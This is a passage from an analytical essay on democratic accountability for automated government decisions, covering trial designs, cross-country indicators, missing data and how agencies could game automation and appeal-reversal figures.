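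Loi and Spielkamp set out a democratic theory in which better decisions do not make up for lost accountability at all. They would call government by a vendor's superior software a benign technocracy. On this theory, citizens have a right to hold public authorities to account, whether or not they ever use it. Loi and Spielkamp regard an official's answerability as merely formal if the public can question the official who uses the software but not the company that designed it.

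This side can also argue that a designer's reading of "income" applies to every claim, and that the designer may work for a company that voters cannot remove.

The opposing argument is that caseworkers' discretion was not under close democratic control before computers either. When a Dutch official turned down a student for arriving by car, voters had no say and parliament had little chance of finding out. On this view, replacing discretion with a rule that parliament wrote can bring decisions closer to what voters' representatives intended. When parliament amends the rule, the software can apply the new version to every claim from the same day, without anyone retraining 100 caseworkers. It can also log each step, and the agency can run last year's claims through a proposed rule to show members of parliament which claimants would lose money. Loi and Spielkamp concede part of this argument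 by accepting that many systems without computers raise the same accountability problems.

The second argument is strongest for fixed rules that parliament has set out in detail. It is much weaker when designers have to interpret a vague term in a statute, or when a model learns its own criteria from past decisions. Automation also does not guarantee a usable record. Swedish auditors found that agencies could not produce a clear and readable account of some automated decisions.

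Before-and-after evidence could settle more of this than further argument. Suppose an agency has 20 regional offices and introduces new software in ten of them a year before the rest, choosing the ten at random. In each office, researchers would take the same measurements before and after the change:

| What researchers would measure | If power moves to designers and vendors | If code serves parliament better |
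|---|---|---|
| Decisions that follow the statute, as judged by experts who don't know how the office decided them | Little change, or a fall | A rise |
| Time until an amendment reaches nearly all decisions | Longer | Shorter |
| Choices about vague terms that a minister or committee has approved | Fewer | More |
| Committee questions that the agency can answer in full | Fewer | More |

If the share of decisions that follow the statute rose from 70 to 92 per cent in the first ten offices, and from 70 to 74 per cent in the others, the software's effect would be about 18 percentage points. In the same trial, amendments might take 11 months instead of three because the contractor had to approve each change. Both sides would then be partly right, because the agency would be applying parliament's rule more faithfully, but parliament would find that rule harder to change.

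Many agencies automated too long ago to run this trial on the original change. Where old paper files survive, experts could re-examine a sample, though the files won't show how readily officials answered questions from parliament. A government that is about to replace fixed rules with machine learning, or to give caseworkers recommendations for the first time, can still collect the "before" figures if it starts early enough.

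### Different countries, and agencies that publish nothing

The same figure can mean different things in different countries. The time an agency takes to change a rule depends partly on the constitution, because some parliaments can pass an amendment in weeks and others need two chambers and a president to agree. Researchers could allow for this by comparing similar benefits within each country. If one country takes 12 months to change a rule for a benefit that officials run by hand and 14 months for one that runs on software, software may account for two months of the delay. If another country takes three months and nine months, software may account for six, even though that country changes both rules faster.

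"Rules that parliament approved" is an even less reliable comparison. An authoritarian government could have its parliament approve every formula in detail and score 100, even if voters could not replace any of its members. The indicator is evidence of democratic control only where elections are free, so an analyst also has to judge whether they are.

Secretive governments may publish nothing, and democracies also leave gaps in what they publish where the state has the most power over individuals. Pamuk describes how the US State Department announced in March 2025 that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. The press reported 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. The students did not see the evidence against them, and the government did not explain what part the AI played. Nobody outside the government could have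 calculated an automation rate or an override rate for these decisions.

An index should show how much missing figures could change its result. Suppose the agencies that publish figures make 80 per cent of a country's decisions about individuals and automate 40 per cent of those. If the remaining agencies automate nothing, the national rate is 32 per cent, and if they automate everything, it is 52 per cent. Publishing this range is better than assuming that the remaining agencies automate at the same rate as the others, and the width of the range is itself useful information. Missing figures do not prove that nobody controls these agencies, since a secret court or committee may oversee them, but without figures voters have to take that control on trust.

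### How agencies could game the figures

Jacobs and Wallach use the term *consequential validity* for the effects of using a measure, including those on the people being measured. When American school districts used scores based on pupils' test results to allocate money and decide whether teachers kept their jobs, schools manipulated the scores and teachers taught to the test. Agencies would have similar incentives if a minister's reputation depended on an indicator.

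The automation rate would be the easiest indicator to manipulate. At five seconds a click, one clerk could "confirm" all 60,000 of the invented agency's automated claims in about 83 hours, or roughly two weeks of full-time work, and reduce the recorded rate to zero. This could leave claimants worse off, because the agency might argue that a person had decided their cases and that legal protections against automated decisions no longer applied.

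Agencies can also game the reversal rate by conceding strong cases before the hearing, which is harder to recognise. Suppose 400 people appeal and 160 would win at the tribunal, a reversal rate of 40 per cent. If the agency concedes 120 of the strongest cases, the tribunal decides the other 280 and reverses 40, so the rate falls to 14 per cent. The 120 claimants get their money sooner, but the tribunal never considers the faulty rule in their cases, and the rule still applies to everyone else. Counting concessions together with reversals would bring the rate back to 40 per cent.

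Indicators are harder to game when they are used together. If a clerk approved 60,000 claims with a click each, without opening the files, the automation rate would fall. But the clerk would catch almost none of the errors planted in those files, and the agency's records would show that nobody had opened them. As long as an outside auditor chooses the planted errors, an agency could improve all of these figures only by having people review the claims.

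### Separate indicators or a single number

As with the country indices, a single score would attract more attention. If the indicators were reported separately, a government could quote only the flattering ones. South's minister, for example, could truthfully announce that people make 95 per cent of the agency's decisions and that its AI register is complete.

But an opposition member with the full set could reply that South's reviewers had missed every planted error. With only the single score, neither of them would know this, and South might even rank above North. Nobody has yet shown that any combination of these indicators predicts whether parliament can change a rule, so there is no scientific basis for choosing the weights. For now, separate indicators are the better choice, provided the government has to publish all of them together, with the same definitions every year and a note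 of which agencies are missing.

Even a good set of indicators will favour things that are easy to count. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that data-driven approaches give too much weight to measurable quantities and may neglect qualities such as trust and freedom. A short written account alongside the figures could cover some of what they miss, such as who can change each system's rules, when parliament last tried to change them, and what happened.

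If a parliament still wanted to combine the indicators into one number, it could debate the weights and vote on them. Members who thought a person should decide every claim would then have to defend that view in public, and a later parliament could change the weights.
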